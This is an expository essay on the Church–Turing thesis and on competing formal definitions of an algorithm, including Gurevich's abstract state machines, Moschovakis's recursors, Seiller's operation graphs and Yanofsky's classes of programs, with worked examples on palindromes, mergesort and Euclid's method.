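Randomised algorithms give up determinism for speed. To test whether 15 is prime, one can pick a smaller number at random, raise it to the 14th power and divide by 15. If 15 were prime, the remainder would be 1. For 2 the remainder is 4, which proves that 15 is not prime, but for 4 it is 1, which proves nothing. Michael Rabin's test adds a further check, so that a composite number passes a round at most a quarter of the time. The chance that it passes twenty independent rounds is less than one in a trillion. Like other randomised methods, the test computes no function that a deterministic algorithm cannot. Endless coin tosses will almost certainly give a sequence that no machine can print, but nobody can choose the sequence in advance, so tossing coins is not a way to calculate any particular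 function.

In a parallel algorithm, one step can change any number of things. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all the cells change together. Turing's clerk can alter only one symbol at a time, but can work out the next stage cell by cell and write it on a new sheet. A Turing machine can do the same if the pattern starts with finitely many live cells, because it then has finitely many at every stage.

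Quantum algorithms combine both departures, since one operation can affect many values and the final measurement has a random result. Describing the state of 50 quantum bits can take more than a quadrillion numbers. With enough paper, a clerk could still calculate the probability of each result to any accuracy, so the standard quantum models compute no new functions either. They may be much faster, which would refute the separate *extended* thesis that a Turing machine can match any physical device with at most a polynomial increase in time. Gurevich treats a quantum circuit as a basic algorithm that relies on something outside it to carry out each quantum operation.

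Interactive algorithms receive data while they run. One example in *Means-Fit Effectivity* watches a variable and, whenever its value becomes "true", reports an error, resets the variable and keeps watching. It computes no function, because it has no final output. The outside source matters more when a procedure does compute a function, because it can supply answers that the procedure could not compute itself. In 1939 Turing described machines that can question an "oracle". With an oracle that correctly answers whether any given program halts, these machines can compute functions that ordinary machines cannot.

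Gurevich's strongest example against the unconstrained thesis, Google Translate, has the same structure. If the service runs forever and every request carries its own identifying number, it determines a function from numbered texts to translations. Gurevich argues that this function is effectively computable, because the service works in practice, and that no Turing machine computes it, because such a machine would have to anticipate future slang. But this shows only that nobody could find the right machine in advance, not that none exists. The function also leaves out most of what goes into the translation, including information about new slang, which comes from the people who use it. A machine that also received the program and data in use at the time of each request could produce the same result. Gurevich expects such replies to become less convincing as technology advances, and adds that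 it is absurd to imagine a real company's service running forever. On Gurevich's view, the unconstrained thesis will turn out to be either false or meaningless.

Mark Burgin, in *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis*, proposes dropping the requirement that an algorithm stop when it has its result. A machine could then write 0, run program n, and change the 0 to 1 if the program halts. Its answer is eventually right and stays right, so in this sense the machine solves the halting problem. But a person who sees a 0 can't tell whether it is final, and so can't rely on it. Church's 1936 description of an algorithm had required that it become "effectively known" when the calculation was over. Burgin calls procedures without this requirement "super-recursive" and points out that there are problems they can't solve either.

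### Recipes

Knuth did not count recipes as algorithms because their instructions are inexact. The philosopher Carol Cleland argued in the 1990s that everyday procedures such as recipes can be effective in the same sense as a Turing machine's instructions. Someone who follows a good recipe for hollandaise sauce reliably gets hollandaise. But Cleland noted that a recipe sets off a physical process: the sauce thickens because of how egg yolk responds to gentle heat, which rearranging symbols cannot bring about. Cleland concluded that the Church–Turing thesis is false if it is about physical processes, and open to question even for functions of numbers. Rapaport, in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, includes "Are recipes algorithms?" among the basic questions of the philosophy of computer science.

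The fact that a Turing machine cannot make sauce does not by itself count against a thesis about functions of numbers. A recipe yields such a function only if people measure what goes in and what comes out, and physics then determines whether a machine could calculate the results. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Doyle suggested that letting a physical system, such as a molecule, settle into equilibrium might count as a basic step of a computation, because it happens "so easily, reproducibly, and mindlessly". Nobody has shown that any system settles in a way that no Turing machine could calculate, but if one does, procedures that use this step might compute functions that no Turing machine can.

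In *Means-Fit Effectivity*, Gurevich accommodates all these procedures by proposing to call an algorithm effective relative to its means if it uses only operations that its underlying machinery reliably provides. Ruler and compass give one notion of effectiveness, exact real arithmetic another, and pencil and paper a third. The 1936 thesis concerns only pencil and paper, so discoveries about other tools cannot refute it.

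### People and machines

People who disagree about the Church–Turing thesis often have different kinds of computation in mind. Peter Shor, who discovered the quantum algorithm for factoring, objected online that Dershowitz and Gurevich's axioms cover neither randomised nor quantum computation. He concluded that the axioms are false in the real world, though the thesis is "probably true". Gurevich replies in the 2025 paper that the axioms describe the deterministic procedures that logicians had in mind from the 1930s to the 1950s. Those procedures are the subject of the classical thesis, which he distinguishes from a physical thesis about what any physical process can compute.

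Gandy (1980) was perhaps the first to separate the two explicitly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He gave the name "Thesis M" to the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a machine can. He observed that it fails for some imaginary machines that obey Newton's laws, with rigid rods of any length and messengers of unlimited speed, and he also set aside analogue machines. For deterministic devices that work in separate steps, he proposed four principles:

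1. One can describe each state of the machine as a finite arrangement of parts, which may contain smaller parts.
2. There is a limit on how deeply parts can lie within parts.
3. A limited number of types of part is enough to build any state, and the parts fit together in only one way.
4. What happens to a part in one step depends only on its immediate surroundings.

The physical reasons for these principles are that parts can't be arbitrarily small and signals can't travel arbitrarily fast. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any device that satisfies all four. In the Game of Life, for instance, a cell and its eight neighbours have only 512 possible patterns, so a finite table gives the next state of every cell, however many cells change at once.

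It is less clear that every step-by-step machine satisfies the principles. Some asynchronous algorithms, whose parts don't run in step with each other, don't satisfy them. Gurevich doubts that many real devices do, because a physical version of the Game of Life could not keep its cells in step as the pattern grew.

There are also imaginary counterexamples. An *accelerating Turing machine* does each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes a second, infinitely many steps take two seconds, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Suppose the machine writes 0, then runs program n and changes the 0 to 1 if n halts. After two seconds, the digit correctly shows whether n halts. Real signals are too slow for this. The fiftieth step would have to take less than two millionths of a billionth of a second, in which light travels about half a thousandth of a millimetre.

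A *relativistic computer* runs at ordinary speed. In a design by Gábor Etesi and István Németi, the computer stays outside a rotating black hole while the programmer falls in. Gravity affects their clocks so differently that the computer can run forever while only a finite time passes for the programmer. The computer sends a signal if program n halts. If no signal has arrived by a certain point in the fall, the programmer can conclude that the program never halts. Németi and his colleagues say that this doesn't conflict with accepted physics, though the computer would need unlimited time and memory. Gandy's theorem doesn't apply, because his principles describe how each state follows from the one before. The programmer learns the answer after an infinite series of states with no last member.

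Neither device affects the thesis of 1936, which is about what a person can do with pencil and paper in finitely many steps. If someone built a relativistic computer, there would still be no pencil-and-paper method for solving the halting problem, but people would have another way to get the answers. The thesis would then matter much less to anyone who wanted to know whether a particular program halts.

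*On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) objects to this defence. It says that the thesis was traditionally about whatever one can compute by applying finitely many definite rules, and that Copeland and others restricted it to human beings so that it would not turn out false if more powerful machines were possible. Whatever their motive, the evidence from 1936 supports the restriction. Turing's argument is about a human clerk, and the decision problem called for a method that people could follow. Gandy wrote in 1988 that Turing did not claim that the same limits apply to mechanical devices.

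Current usage is broader. Many computer science textbooks state the thesis without mentioning people, and *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) deliberately groups together "effectively computable", "computable by an algorithm" and "computable by a harnessable physical process".

### Growth or a change of subject

Someone who agrees with Gödel that the concept of 1936 was exact can accept all of this. They can say that the concept has stayed the same and that people have stretched the word "algorithm" to cover other concepts. Gurevich is closer to this position than the talk of a moving target suggests. He wrote of the 1930s that "People recognized algorithms when they saw them." The comparison with numbers also fits both views. Accepting complex numbers gave mathematicians a wider notion of number, but the older, exact notion remained within it, and it is still true that no real number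 has the square −1.

How people treated similar cases earlier can show whether a concept has grown. In the 1936 paper, Turing mentioned "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. He called them machines and set them aside only for that paper, which makes the later acceptance of randomised algorithms look like growth. When he introduced oracles three years later, he said only that an oracle "cannot be a machine". Someone who counted a procedure with a halting oracle as effective would therefore be replacing the concept, not extending it.

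Disagreement among informed people is also evidence that the existing use of a word leaves a question open. For example, mathematicians who knew everything about the hollow cube still disagreed about whether it was a polyhedron. By contrast, if people who understood the 1936 notion of an effective method had agreed that it excludes coin tosses, that would suggest that later writers who allowed them crossed an existing boundary.

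One can also ask whether a new kind of procedure serves Hilbert and Ackermann's purpose, which was to settle questions by a routine that anyone could follow. Rabin's primality test nearly does, since anyone with a coin and enough patience could carry it out, with a small risk of error. A recipe for sauce does not, because it doesn't settle a question.

The fact that old theorems still apply is weaker evidence, because the theory also extends smoothly to machines with an oracle, a case that Turing had excluded. The argument that no program solves the halting problem also shows that no machine with an oracle can solve the halting problem for machines with that same oracle.

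Opinion may simply shift, as Gurevich predicts, on whether functions like Google Translate's are effectively computable. He compares this question with "Can machines think?" and cites Turing's 1950 forecast that "the use of words" would change until nobody contradicted people who spoke of thinking machines. But we would expect the use of words to change whether or not the concept grew, so such a change wouldn't show whether it had.

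There may sometimes be no definite answer to whether a word's meaning has changed. Waismann asked whether the word "time" changed its meaning when people learned to measure time, and answered that "meaning" is "too blurred" an expression for such questions. Shapiro says the same of computability before and after the 1930s. This uncertainty matters little for the Church–Turing thesis, because the standard randomised, parallel and quantum algorithms compute the same functions as Turing machines. It matters more for a definition of "algorithm", which must either allow a coin toss as a step or exclude it.

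## Proposals to define the algorithm and not only the function it computes

Even if the Church–Turing thesis is true, it does not define an algorithm. It concerns which functions people can calculate by rote, so it treats Euclid's division method, his subtraction method and factoring only as ways of computing the same function, the greatest common divisor. Gurevich argues in *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000) that Church and Turing formalised the notion of a computable function in 1936, not the notion of an algorithm, as many people believe. He writes that "there is more to an algorithm than the function it computes". A Turing machine may give the same outputs as an algorithm but reach them in a very different way.

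### Palindromes on one tape and on two

A palindrome is a string that reads the same in both directions, such as 0110. A one-tape machine can test for palindromes by comparing the two ends. It erases the symbol at one end, records it in its state, moves to the other end, checks that the symbol there matches, and erases that one too. It then repeats the process from there. For a string of n symbols, the trips between ends take about n, n − 1, n − 2, ... steps, for a total of about n²/2.

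A machine with two tapes can copy the string onto its second tape, bring one head back to the start, and then read the two copies in opposite directions, comparing one pair of symbols per step. This takes about 3n steps for a string of n symbols, so a string of 1,000 symbols takes about 3,000 steps, compared with about 500,000 for the one-tape method.

According to *Old ideas and lower bounds on SAT* (2010), Frederick Hennie proved that every one-tape machine needs on the order of n² steps to recognise palindromes. Lecture notes from York University, *Time lower bound for palindromes* (2008), explain that the symbols to compare are far apart and the head can carry only the information its state records, so it has to make many trips between them.

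A counting argument makes this exact. Suppose a machine with ten states runs on palindromes of 300 symbols, each made up of any string of a hundred 0s and 1s, then a hundred 0s, then the first hundred symbols in reverse. For any boundary between two cells in the middle part, we can list the states in which the head crosses it.

1. Suppose two different palindromes of this kind produce the same list at this boundary.
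2. Join the part of one that lies left of the boundary to the part of the other that lies right of it. Only the state carries anything across, so on each side the head behaves as it did before. The machine therefore accepts the joined string, which is not a palindrome.
3. So a correct machine must produce a different list for each of these palindromes, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, which is more than 10³⁰.
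4. Only about 10²⁹ lists have fewer than 30 entries. For more than nine-tenths of the palindromes, then, the head crosses the boundary at least 30 times.
5. The same goes for each of the hundred or so boundaries in the middle, so the machine takes more than 2,700 steps on average.

If the strings are twice as long, there are twice as many boundaries, and the head must cross each one twice as often, so the number of steps grows as n².

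Laying out the machine's single tape as a grid, or in more dimensions, brings distant symbols closer together. Biedl, Buss and colleagues (2003) proved in *Palindrome Recognition Using a Multidimensional Tape* that the test then takes time of order n²/log n. This saves only a factor of order log n, which is about 20 for a million symbols, whereas a second tape makes the test more than a hundred thousand times faster.

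All these machines compute the same functions. Gurevich concludes that a model can be complete for functions without being complete for algorithms. A one-tape machine can imitate the two-tape one by moving back and forth between two copies, but it cannot compare a new pair of symbols at every step, as the two-tape method does to run fast. If the number of steps is part of an algorithm, then this imitation is a different algorithm, and one-tape machines lack the original. Moschovakis similarly holds, in *On founding the theory of algorithms*, that Turing's machines capture what is mechanically computable but do not faithfully model mechanical computation.

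### States and transitions

After Gurevich moved from mathematics to computer science in 1982, he noticed that different compilers interpreted the same programming language differently, and wondered what a program's exact meaning was. In principle, translating the program into a Turing machine would answer this, but the machine's steps on single symbols would obscure what the program was doing. Gurevich wanted machines that could follow any algorithm step for step, at the level of detail people use to describe it.

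Gurevich defines an algorithm as a system with a set of states, some of them initial, and a rule that takes each state to the next. A *sequential* algorithm is one that satisfies the three general postulates in his and Dershowitz's proof of the thesis, so its states are structures with named functions on them and each step does a limited amount of work. An abstract state machine is a program of conditional assignments that runs repeatedly.

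The proof of the thesis relied on the main theorem, which is that for every sequential algorithm there is an abstract state machine with the same states, the same initial states and the same rule for getting from one state to the next. This is a much stronger correspondence than producing the same outputs, and also stronger than a simulation in which the machine takes many steps for each step of the algorithm.

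Gurevich's machine for Euclid's method has two inputs, a and b, and puts the answer in d:

```
if b = 0 then d := a
else if b = 1 then d := 1
else do at the same time
    a := b
    b := a mod b
```

Here "mod" gives the remainder. With 1071 and 462 the machine goes through the same pairs of numbers as Euclid's method, and after it reaches 21 and 0, one more step puts 21 in d.

The program's last two assignments must happen together so that both use the old values. If the machine carried out a := b first, a would become 462, b would become the remainder of 462 divided by 462, which is 0, and the answer would be 462. The line for b = 1 only saves a step, since nothing larger than 1 divides 1.

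The machine needs no encoding or tape head. Each division is one step because people who describe the method treat it as one. Gurevich handles Markov's normal algorithms in the same way. Finding the leftmost place where a replacement rule fits may require searching the whole string, which Turing's clerk could not do in one step. Markov treated this search as basic, so it is a built-in operation of the abstract state machine.

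Gurevich does not think it matters much what kind of object an algorithm ultimately is. Mathematicians have two standard definitions of the real numbers, and either one works because both give the same structure. He finds it convenient to say that an algorithm's states are structures, but thinks it is enough for structures to represent them faithfully.

### Recursive equations

Moschovakis starts from mergesort, a method for putting a list in order. It splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the two sorted halves. Two equations describe it:

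- sort(u) is u if the list u has at most one item. Otherwise sort(u) = merge(sort(left half of u), sort(right half of u)).
- merge(v, w) is w if v is empty, and v if w is empty. Otherwise compare the first items of v and w. If the first item of v is less than or equal to that of w, the result is that item and then merge(rest of v, w). If not, it is the first item of w and then merge(v, rest of w).

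Take the list 6, 2, 9, 4. The left half is 6, 2, and merging the single items 6 and 2 takes one comparison and gives 2, 6. The right half gives 4, 9 in the same way. To merge 2, 6 with 4, 9:

1. Compare 2 with 4, and put down 2.
2. Compare 6 with 4, and put down 4.
3. Compare 6 with 9, and put down 6.
4. Only the 9 remains, so put it down without a comparison.

The result is 2, 4, 6, 9, after five comparisons in all. The two equations are enough to prove that mergesort never needs more than n log₂ n comparisons for a list of n items, which is 8 for four items.

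It begins with merging, which takes no comparisons if one of the two lists is empty. Otherwise, one comparison leaves one fewer item to merge. Merging two lists with m items in total therefore takes at most m − 1 comparisons.

Suppose the list has 2ᵏ items. We can show by induction on k that sorting it takes at most k × 2ᵏ comparisons. For k = 0 the list has one item and sorting takes none. Suppose the claim is true for k, and take a list of length 2ᵏ⁺¹. Sorting each half takes at most k × 2ᵏ comparisons, so sorting both takes at most k × 2ᵏ⁺¹. Merging them takes at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 more, so the total is less than (k + 1) × 2ᵏ⁺¹, which proves the claim for k + 1. For a list of n items, k is log₂ n, so the bound is n log₂ n. The same argument works for other lengths, with a little more arithmetic and the logarithm rounded up. Sorting 1,024 items takes at most 10,240 comparisons, whereas comparing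 every pair would take 523,776.

This is the proof that students learn, and Moschovakis points out a gap in it. The equations are statements about functions, but the limit on the number of comparisons is a statement about a calculation. To close the gap, he replaces the ordering in the equations with a partial one, which is defined for only some comparisons. One can then prove that for every list of length 2ᵏ there is a partial ordering that is defined for at most k × 2ᵏ comparisons and still lets the equations determine the sorted list. For 6, 2, 9, 4, it is enough to compare 6 with 2, 9 with 4, 2 with 4, 6 with 4, and 6 with 9, leaving out 2 with 9. A procedure extracted from the equations should work just as well with the partial ordering. It therefore cannot make any other comparison, because that comparison would never return a result.

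### Why no machine is mergesort

If an algorithm is a machine, some machine should be mergesort. Programmers and compilers can turn the equations into machines, but Moschovakis notes that there are many ways to do it. One machine sorts the left half before the right, another sorts the right half first, and a third sorts both at once. Someone who writes mergesort in Pascal, C and Lisp and compiles all three programs gets three machines, and there is no more reason to call one of them the algorithm than another.

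If mergesort were identified with one arbitrarily chosen machine, it would be hard to explain what the other machines have to do with it. The natural explanation is that they all implement the same algorithm, which presupposes an algorithm separate from all of them. Choosing the most general machine does not help, since people want to know that the n log₂ n bound applies to every implementation. The proof of the bound also ignores everything that distinguishes the machines, including the order in which they sort the halves. Moschovakis concludes that mergesort's equations determine a single object, the algorithm, which machines implement.

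He calls the object a *recursor*. It has three ingredients:

- some unknowns, which may themselves be functions. Mergesort has two, sort and merge.
- for each unknown, a mapping that gives it in terms of the input and all the unknowns. In mergesort these are the right-hand sides of the two equations.
- an output mapping, which gives the result in terms of the input and the unknowns. For mergesort the result is sort(u).

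Equations can have many solutions; every function satisfies f(x) = f(x), for example. The recursor uses the *least* solution, which has values only where the equations force them. For f(x) = f(x) it has no values, which fits a program that does nothing except call itself.

One reaches the least solution in rounds, starting with functions that have no values and applying the equations repeatedly. In mergesort, round 1 gives sort(u) for every list with at most one item, and merge(v, w) whenever v or w is empty. Round 2 adds the merge of 6 with 2, round 3 adds sort(6, 2), and round 5 adds sort(6, 2, 9, 4). Moschovakis requires the mappings to be *continuous*, which roughly means that any finite part of a result depends on only a finite part of the unknowns. This guarantees that the rounds lead to a solution.

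A recursor may consist only of an output function, with no unknowns, and that function may be uncomputable. Moschovakis therefore defines an algorithm relative to a set of given operations, as a recursor that can be built from them in specified ways. For mergesort, the given operations are comparing two items, taking lists apart and putting them together. The definition also covers methods whose output never ends, such as the sieve of Eratosthenes when it prints one prime after another.

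### How to compute 3²

Gurevich agrees that recursors are useful for analysing algorithms but doubts that they are algorithms. His example is the pair of equations for powers of a positive whole number x:

- exp(x, 0) = 1
- exp(x, y + 1) = x × exp(x, y)

Someone who uses these to find 3² will probably write 3 × 3¹, then 3 × (3 × 3⁰), then 3 × (3 × 1), and get 9. A programming language would normally do the same. But a recursor's meaning lies only in its least solution, and the only process in the theory is the series of rounds. For every x, round 1 gives x⁰, round 2 gives x¹, and round 3 gives x². Nothing in the theory determines whether a person who wants 3² should stop after round 3 or wait until the whole function is complete. Nobody could carry out the rounds literally anyway, because each one produces infinitely many values.

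Blass and Gurevich's *Algorithms vs. Machines* (2002) had already raised a similar problem for mergesort. One can follow the two equations from the bottom up, sorting all strings of one letter, then all strings of two letters, and so on. With 26 letters, the 676 strings of two letters alone would take 676 comparisons, while the bound for a string of four letters is 8. One could even sort by a completely different method and then check that the results satisfy the equations. Blass and Gurevich conclude that the equations are a specification, and that to get an algorithm one must add the "fine print" that excludes such methods. They expect that an abstract state machine could then express the result.

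Under Moschovakis's definition, roughly, a machine implements a recursor only if the recursor's abstract computations are embedded in the machine's. In Blass and Gurevich's dialogue, the student Quisani tests this definition on the factorial function. Quisani takes a couple of pages to verify that a program that multiplies n by n − 1, then by n − 2 and so on meets the definition. A machine that builds a table upwards from 0 apparently doesn't. The bottom-up version of mergesort should fail too, since Moschovakis intends the bound on comparisons to carry over to every implementation.

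A recursor also contains more than a function. Its equations fix which values depend on which others. For example, 3² depends on 3¹ and 3⁰, but not on 2¹. Moschovakis's exact version of the bound uses this dependence. Gurevich's example shows that a recursor is not a process, but Moschovakis leaves the process to the implementation. They disagree about whether a method that doesn't fix the order of the work can be an algorithm. Ordinary usage fits Moschovakis's view, because people teach mergesort without saying which half to sort first. But they do tell students to split the list, sort the halves and merge them, and Gurevich is right that the bare equations don't contain this instruction.

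Gurevich also objects that recursors seem too abstract to include the details of how an algorithm stores data. Many fast algorithms depend on clever ways of doing this, for instance on moving pointers to large objects instead of the objects themselves. He also doubts that the approach extends to distributed algorithms, in which many processes exchange messages. Moschovakis has worked on extending it to concurrent processes, and acknowledges that this poses serious difficulties.

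### Recursion in an abstract state machine

Gurevich and Spielmann (1997), in *Recursive Abstract State Machines*, report that the only objection to the sequential version of Gurevich's thesis had been that abstract state machines do not capture recursion properly. They answered it by treating recursion as a computation by many agents.

Blass and Gurevich use this idea to write a machine for mergesort. Whenever an agent needs the value of sort or merge, it creates a new agent, a "vassal", and waits for the vassal's result. To sort 6, 2, 9, 4, one agent creates two vassals for the halves, and each of these creates two more for the single items, making seven agents in all. Merging takes another eight, because an agent that merges two lists puts down one item and creates a vassal to merge the rest. Five of the eight make a comparison, the same number as in the calculation by hand.

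The program does not fix the order in which agents act, so a run may sort the left half first, sort the right half first, or alternate between them. This is a good answer to Moschovakis's complaint that a machine has to choose an order. However, the machine falls outside the theorem about sequential algorithms, because the number of agents has no fixed limit and a state may have several possible successors. The program also has features that nobody would count as part of mergesort. For example, each agent that sorts has a special mode called "Halfway" because the notation does not allow one recursive call inside another, a restriction that Blass and Gurevich themselves call artificial. More recently, computer scientists have added a postulate about recursion to Gurevich's three and proved a corresponding theorem for recursive sequential algorithms.

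### A graph of operations

In *Mathematical Informatics*, published in May 2026, Seiller sets four requirements for a definition of "algorithm":

1. It should distinguish algorithms from the programs that implement them.
2. It should not depend on any particular model of computation.
3. It should come with a mathematically exact notion of implementation.
4. It should allow people to compare algorithms and implementations in a meaningful way.

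Seiller thinks that abstract state machines give an inadequate account of implementation, and that the theory around them does not distinguish an algorithm from a program. He finds recursors closer to what people mean by an algorithm, but objects that Moschovakis's notion of implementation ignores how a machine represents the data, such as whether it writes numbers in binary or as strokes. This objection is fair, because the palindrome and Turing machine examples show how much depends on such choices. His other objection, that recursors cover only recursive functions, seems too strong, since Moschovakis allows any operations to be taken as given, including ones that no machine can carry out.

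Seiller's own definition separates control from data. The control is a finite graph with a start and an end, in which each arrow carries the name of an operation. The data is a set of values together with operations on them. Euclid's division method needs five arrows:

| From | Operation | To |
|---|---|---|
| start | check that y is 0 | end |
| start | check that y is not 0 | 1 |
| 1 | z := x mod y | 2 |
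| 2 | x := y | 3 |
| 3 | y := z | start |

A check is an operation that does not change the data and can be applied only when its condition holds, so exactly one arrow can be followed at the start. When the calculation reaches the end, x holds the answer.

A program is a graph of the same kind, but its arrows carry the basic instructions of one model of computation, such as "move right" for a Turing machine. To get from an algorithm to a program:

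1. Choose a model of computation and a way of representing the data in it, such as binary numbers on a tape.
2. For each operation in the graph, choose a program in that model that carries it out on the represented data.
3. Replace each arrow with its program, and join the programs wherever the arrows met.

Seiller calls this "glueing", and a program implements an algorithm exactly when someone could produce it this way. For Euclid's method, a Turing machine that finds remainders in binary could replace the third arrow. It might find them by long division or by repeated subtraction, so one program can implement several algorithms. Seiller uses this fact to argue against treating an algorithm as a class of equivalent programs.

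The definition can also leave the operations partly unspecified. One can state axioms for division with remainder, instead of fixing whole numbers as the data, and let the same graph work on anything that satisfies them, such as polynomials. Dividing x² − 1 by x² − 3x + 2 leaves 3x − 3, and dividing x² − 3x + 2 by 3x − 3 leaves no remainder. The last divisor, 3x − 3, is the greatest common divisor, x − 1, up to a constant factor. Under this version of the definition, Euclid's method is the same algorithm whether it is applied to numbers or to polynomials.

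Mergesort fits less well. Its graph has an arrow for sorting the two halves, so sorting is one of the operations the algorithm takes as given. Because a single arrow covers both halves, the graph doesn't fix the order in which they are sorted, which answers Moschovakis's worry about machines that must choose one. But a program could put any sorting method on that arrow, including a very inefficient one, so the n log₂ n bound does not follow from the graph. The recursive equations express the recursion in two lines. Seiller captures it by replacing the sorting arrow with a copy of the whole graph, then doing the same inside each new copy without end. The limit is an infinite graph, although his definition of an algorithm requires a finite one.

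### How much to take for granted

The graph for mergesort is a mild case of a problem with all three definitions, which define algorithms relative to operations already accepted as basic. A graph with a single arrow, labelled "write down the greatest common divisor", also meets Seiller's definition, and every program that computes the greatest common divisor implements it. Gurevich's definition allows an abstract state machine that does the same in one step, if the greatest common divisor is one of the functions in its states. Moschovakis's allows a recursor with no equations. Taking some operations as basic makes it possible to describe Euclid's method without specifying how to divide, but none of the definitions gives a reason why dividing is a reasonable step and writing down the answer is not.

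Seiller argues that the long sequence of matrices that makes up a neural network should not count as an algorithm with each matrix as an operation, because an algorithm should also be a short and intelligible description. He therefore proposes to ask whether a program has a *succinct* algorithm, one whose size becomes a vanishing fraction of the program's as programs get longer. For example, if an algorithm's size may be at most the square root of the program's, a program of a million symbols needs an algorithm of at most a thousand. Seiller argues that most long programs have no succinct algorithm, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs.

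That argument needs a fixed way of turning algorithms into programs, which Seiller mentions but leaves out of the formal definition. Otherwise every program would have a succinct algorithm, namely a graph with a single arrow labelled with the whole program. Once this requirement is added, the result is sound, but it applies to programs picked at random, and the programs people write and the networks they train are not random. Seiller leaves open whether succinct algorithms can be recovered from trained networks.

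Papayannopoulos (2022), in *Some Philosophical Remarks on the Current Definitions of Algorithms*, argues that the informal concept of an algorithm contains tensions, and that any formal definition has to trade some requirements against others. The three proposals fit this description. Moschovakis gets the shortest proof about mergesort by leaving out the order of the work. Gurevich fixes the level of detail in advance and so gets an exact match of every step. Seiller's account of implementation is the most explicit about representations but the most awkward for recursion.

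### What to tell the public

In 2012 Moshe Vardi, editor of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, asked in its pages what an algorithm is. He described recursors and abstract state machines, and suggested that both were definitions and might even be logically equivalent. Hill wrote to the magazine to ask for a less formal account. Telling people that an algorithm is a recursor, Hill argues, is like telling them that the number 2 is the set {∅, {∅}}, whose members are the empty set and the set that contains only the empty set. Set theorists define 2 this way, but the definition is likely to leave an interested member of the public more confused.

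Hill's concern is practical, because citizens, managers and legislators need to discuss software with the engineers who write it. Google's PageRank algorithm, for example, ranks a web page by the authority of the pages that link to it. People who understand that such a calculation must start from particular numbers can ask where those numbers come from. The definition of a recursor would not help them think of that question.

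Moschovakis had used the same example of the number 2 to explain what formal definitions are for. The set is useful because it has the properties that matter for counting to two, and any other set with two members would do as well, but nobody seriously thinks that 2 *is* that set. Likewise, a recursor is supposed to have the mathematical properties of an algorithm without being what people mean by the word. Hill accepts that such work is worthwhile and means to complement it. An engineer could use Hill's definition, in which an algorithm is a finite, effective structure of commands, to explain PageRank to a legislator, but nobody could use it to prove the bound on mergesort's comparisons.

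## Whether "the same algorithm" can be defined

Recursors, abstract state machines and Seiller's graphs are all candidates for the kind of object an algorithm is. People seem able to judge whether two programs express the same algorithm without using any of them. In a panel discussion published in 2001, the American logician Richard Shore asked for a formal definition that would settle such questions. It had to allow programs in different languages to express the same algorithm, and programs that compute the same function to express different ones. He also wanted a conclusive argument for the definition and a counterpart of the Church–Turing thesis. Shore counted the problem among three that were "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) agree with him in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* and argue that no such definition exists.

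### Classes of programs

The natural answer to Shore uses an *equivalence relation*, which divides things into separate classes. Everything is related to itself, and if A is related to B, then B is related to A. The relation is also *transitive*, so if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C. "Has the same value as" is an equivalence relation among fractions. The fractions 3/5, 6/10 and 3000/5000 have the same value, and mathematicians define the rational number they express as the class of all fractions with that value.

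Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, proposes to define an algorithm in the same way, as the class of all the programs that express it. If a teacher explains mergesort and each student programs it, the students will write different programs that all express the same algorithm.

Computing the same function is too coarse a criterion for being the same algorithm, because it groups mergesort with every other sorting method. Requiring identical text is too fine, because renaming a variable would then produce a different algorithm. The right relation must lie between these two. The squeezing argument for the Church–Turing thesis also placed an informal notion between two exact ones, but those exact notions turned out to coincide. Here the two relations are far apart, since every computable function has infinitely many programs.

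Yanofsky first circulated a relation of the intermediate kind in 2006. His programs compute primitive recursive functions, and they combine parts by doing one thing after another, doing two things to the same input and keeping both results, or repeating something n times. He lists fifteen rules for when two programs are "essentially" the same. Under these rules, merging two unrelated loops into one gives essentially the same program, and so does regrouping the steps of a loop. For example, one program repeats "double, then add 1" n times and then doubles once more, while another doubles first and then repeats "add 1, then double" n times. Starting from 3 with n = 2, both go through 6, 7, 14, 15 and 30.

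The programs themselves obey hardly any general laws. Even doing "A then B" followed by C is a different program from doing A followed by "B then C", because the parts are grouped differently. The classes obey the standard laws of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how operations combine. Yanofsky proves that his system of classes is the most basic one with these laws for sequence, pairing and repetition. This means there is exactly one way to map it into any other such system while preserving the three operations. The classes still differ from functions, because several classes can satisfy a pair of recursion equations that only one function satisfies.

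Each rule looks harmless alone, but together they have consequences that few people would accept. One rule lets us replace a program that computes a value once and uses it twice with a program that computes the value twice. A program can double a number thirty times with thirty additions, by adding the number to itself, then adding the result to itself, and so on. If we apply the rule at every stage, each addition computes both of its inputs from scratch, and the program makes 2³⁰ − 1 additions, more than a billion. Under Yanofsky's relation, the two programs are the same algorithm. He measures complexity by how deeply loops are nested, which this change doesn't affect.

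Yanofsky thinks whether two programs are the same is "really a subjective decision", and he expects others to add to his rules or remove some of them.

### Where informed people disagree

Blass and colleagues limit their argument to ordinary step-by-step algorithms, because a relation that defined sameness for all algorithms would have to work for these too. They use abstract state machines as their programs because choosing Turing machines could settle in advance whether two algorithms are the same. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm can become the same program.

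People can reasonably disagree about whether these two versions are the same algorithm. The subtraction method is slower, and children who have not yet learned to divide can follow it. But most mathematicians call either one "the Euclidean algorithm", and when asked what that is, they usually describe the division method, although Euclid gave the subtraction method.

Another version uses the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number in place of the remainder. For 50 and 30, ordinary division gives remainders of 20, 10 and 0. But 50 is only 10 away from 60, so the other version goes straight to 10 and then to 0. The two runs share only their beginning and end, yet people use Euclid's name for both.

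Another method keeps the original numbers and tests a shrinking candidate against them. For 1071 and 462, the candidate starts at 1071. Whenever it doesn't divide one of the numbers evenly, the remainder becomes the new candidate, which gives 462, 147, 42 and finally 21. Blass and colleagues think this method uses a different idea, but they don't guarantee that everyone would agree, or that "the same idea" has a clear meaning.

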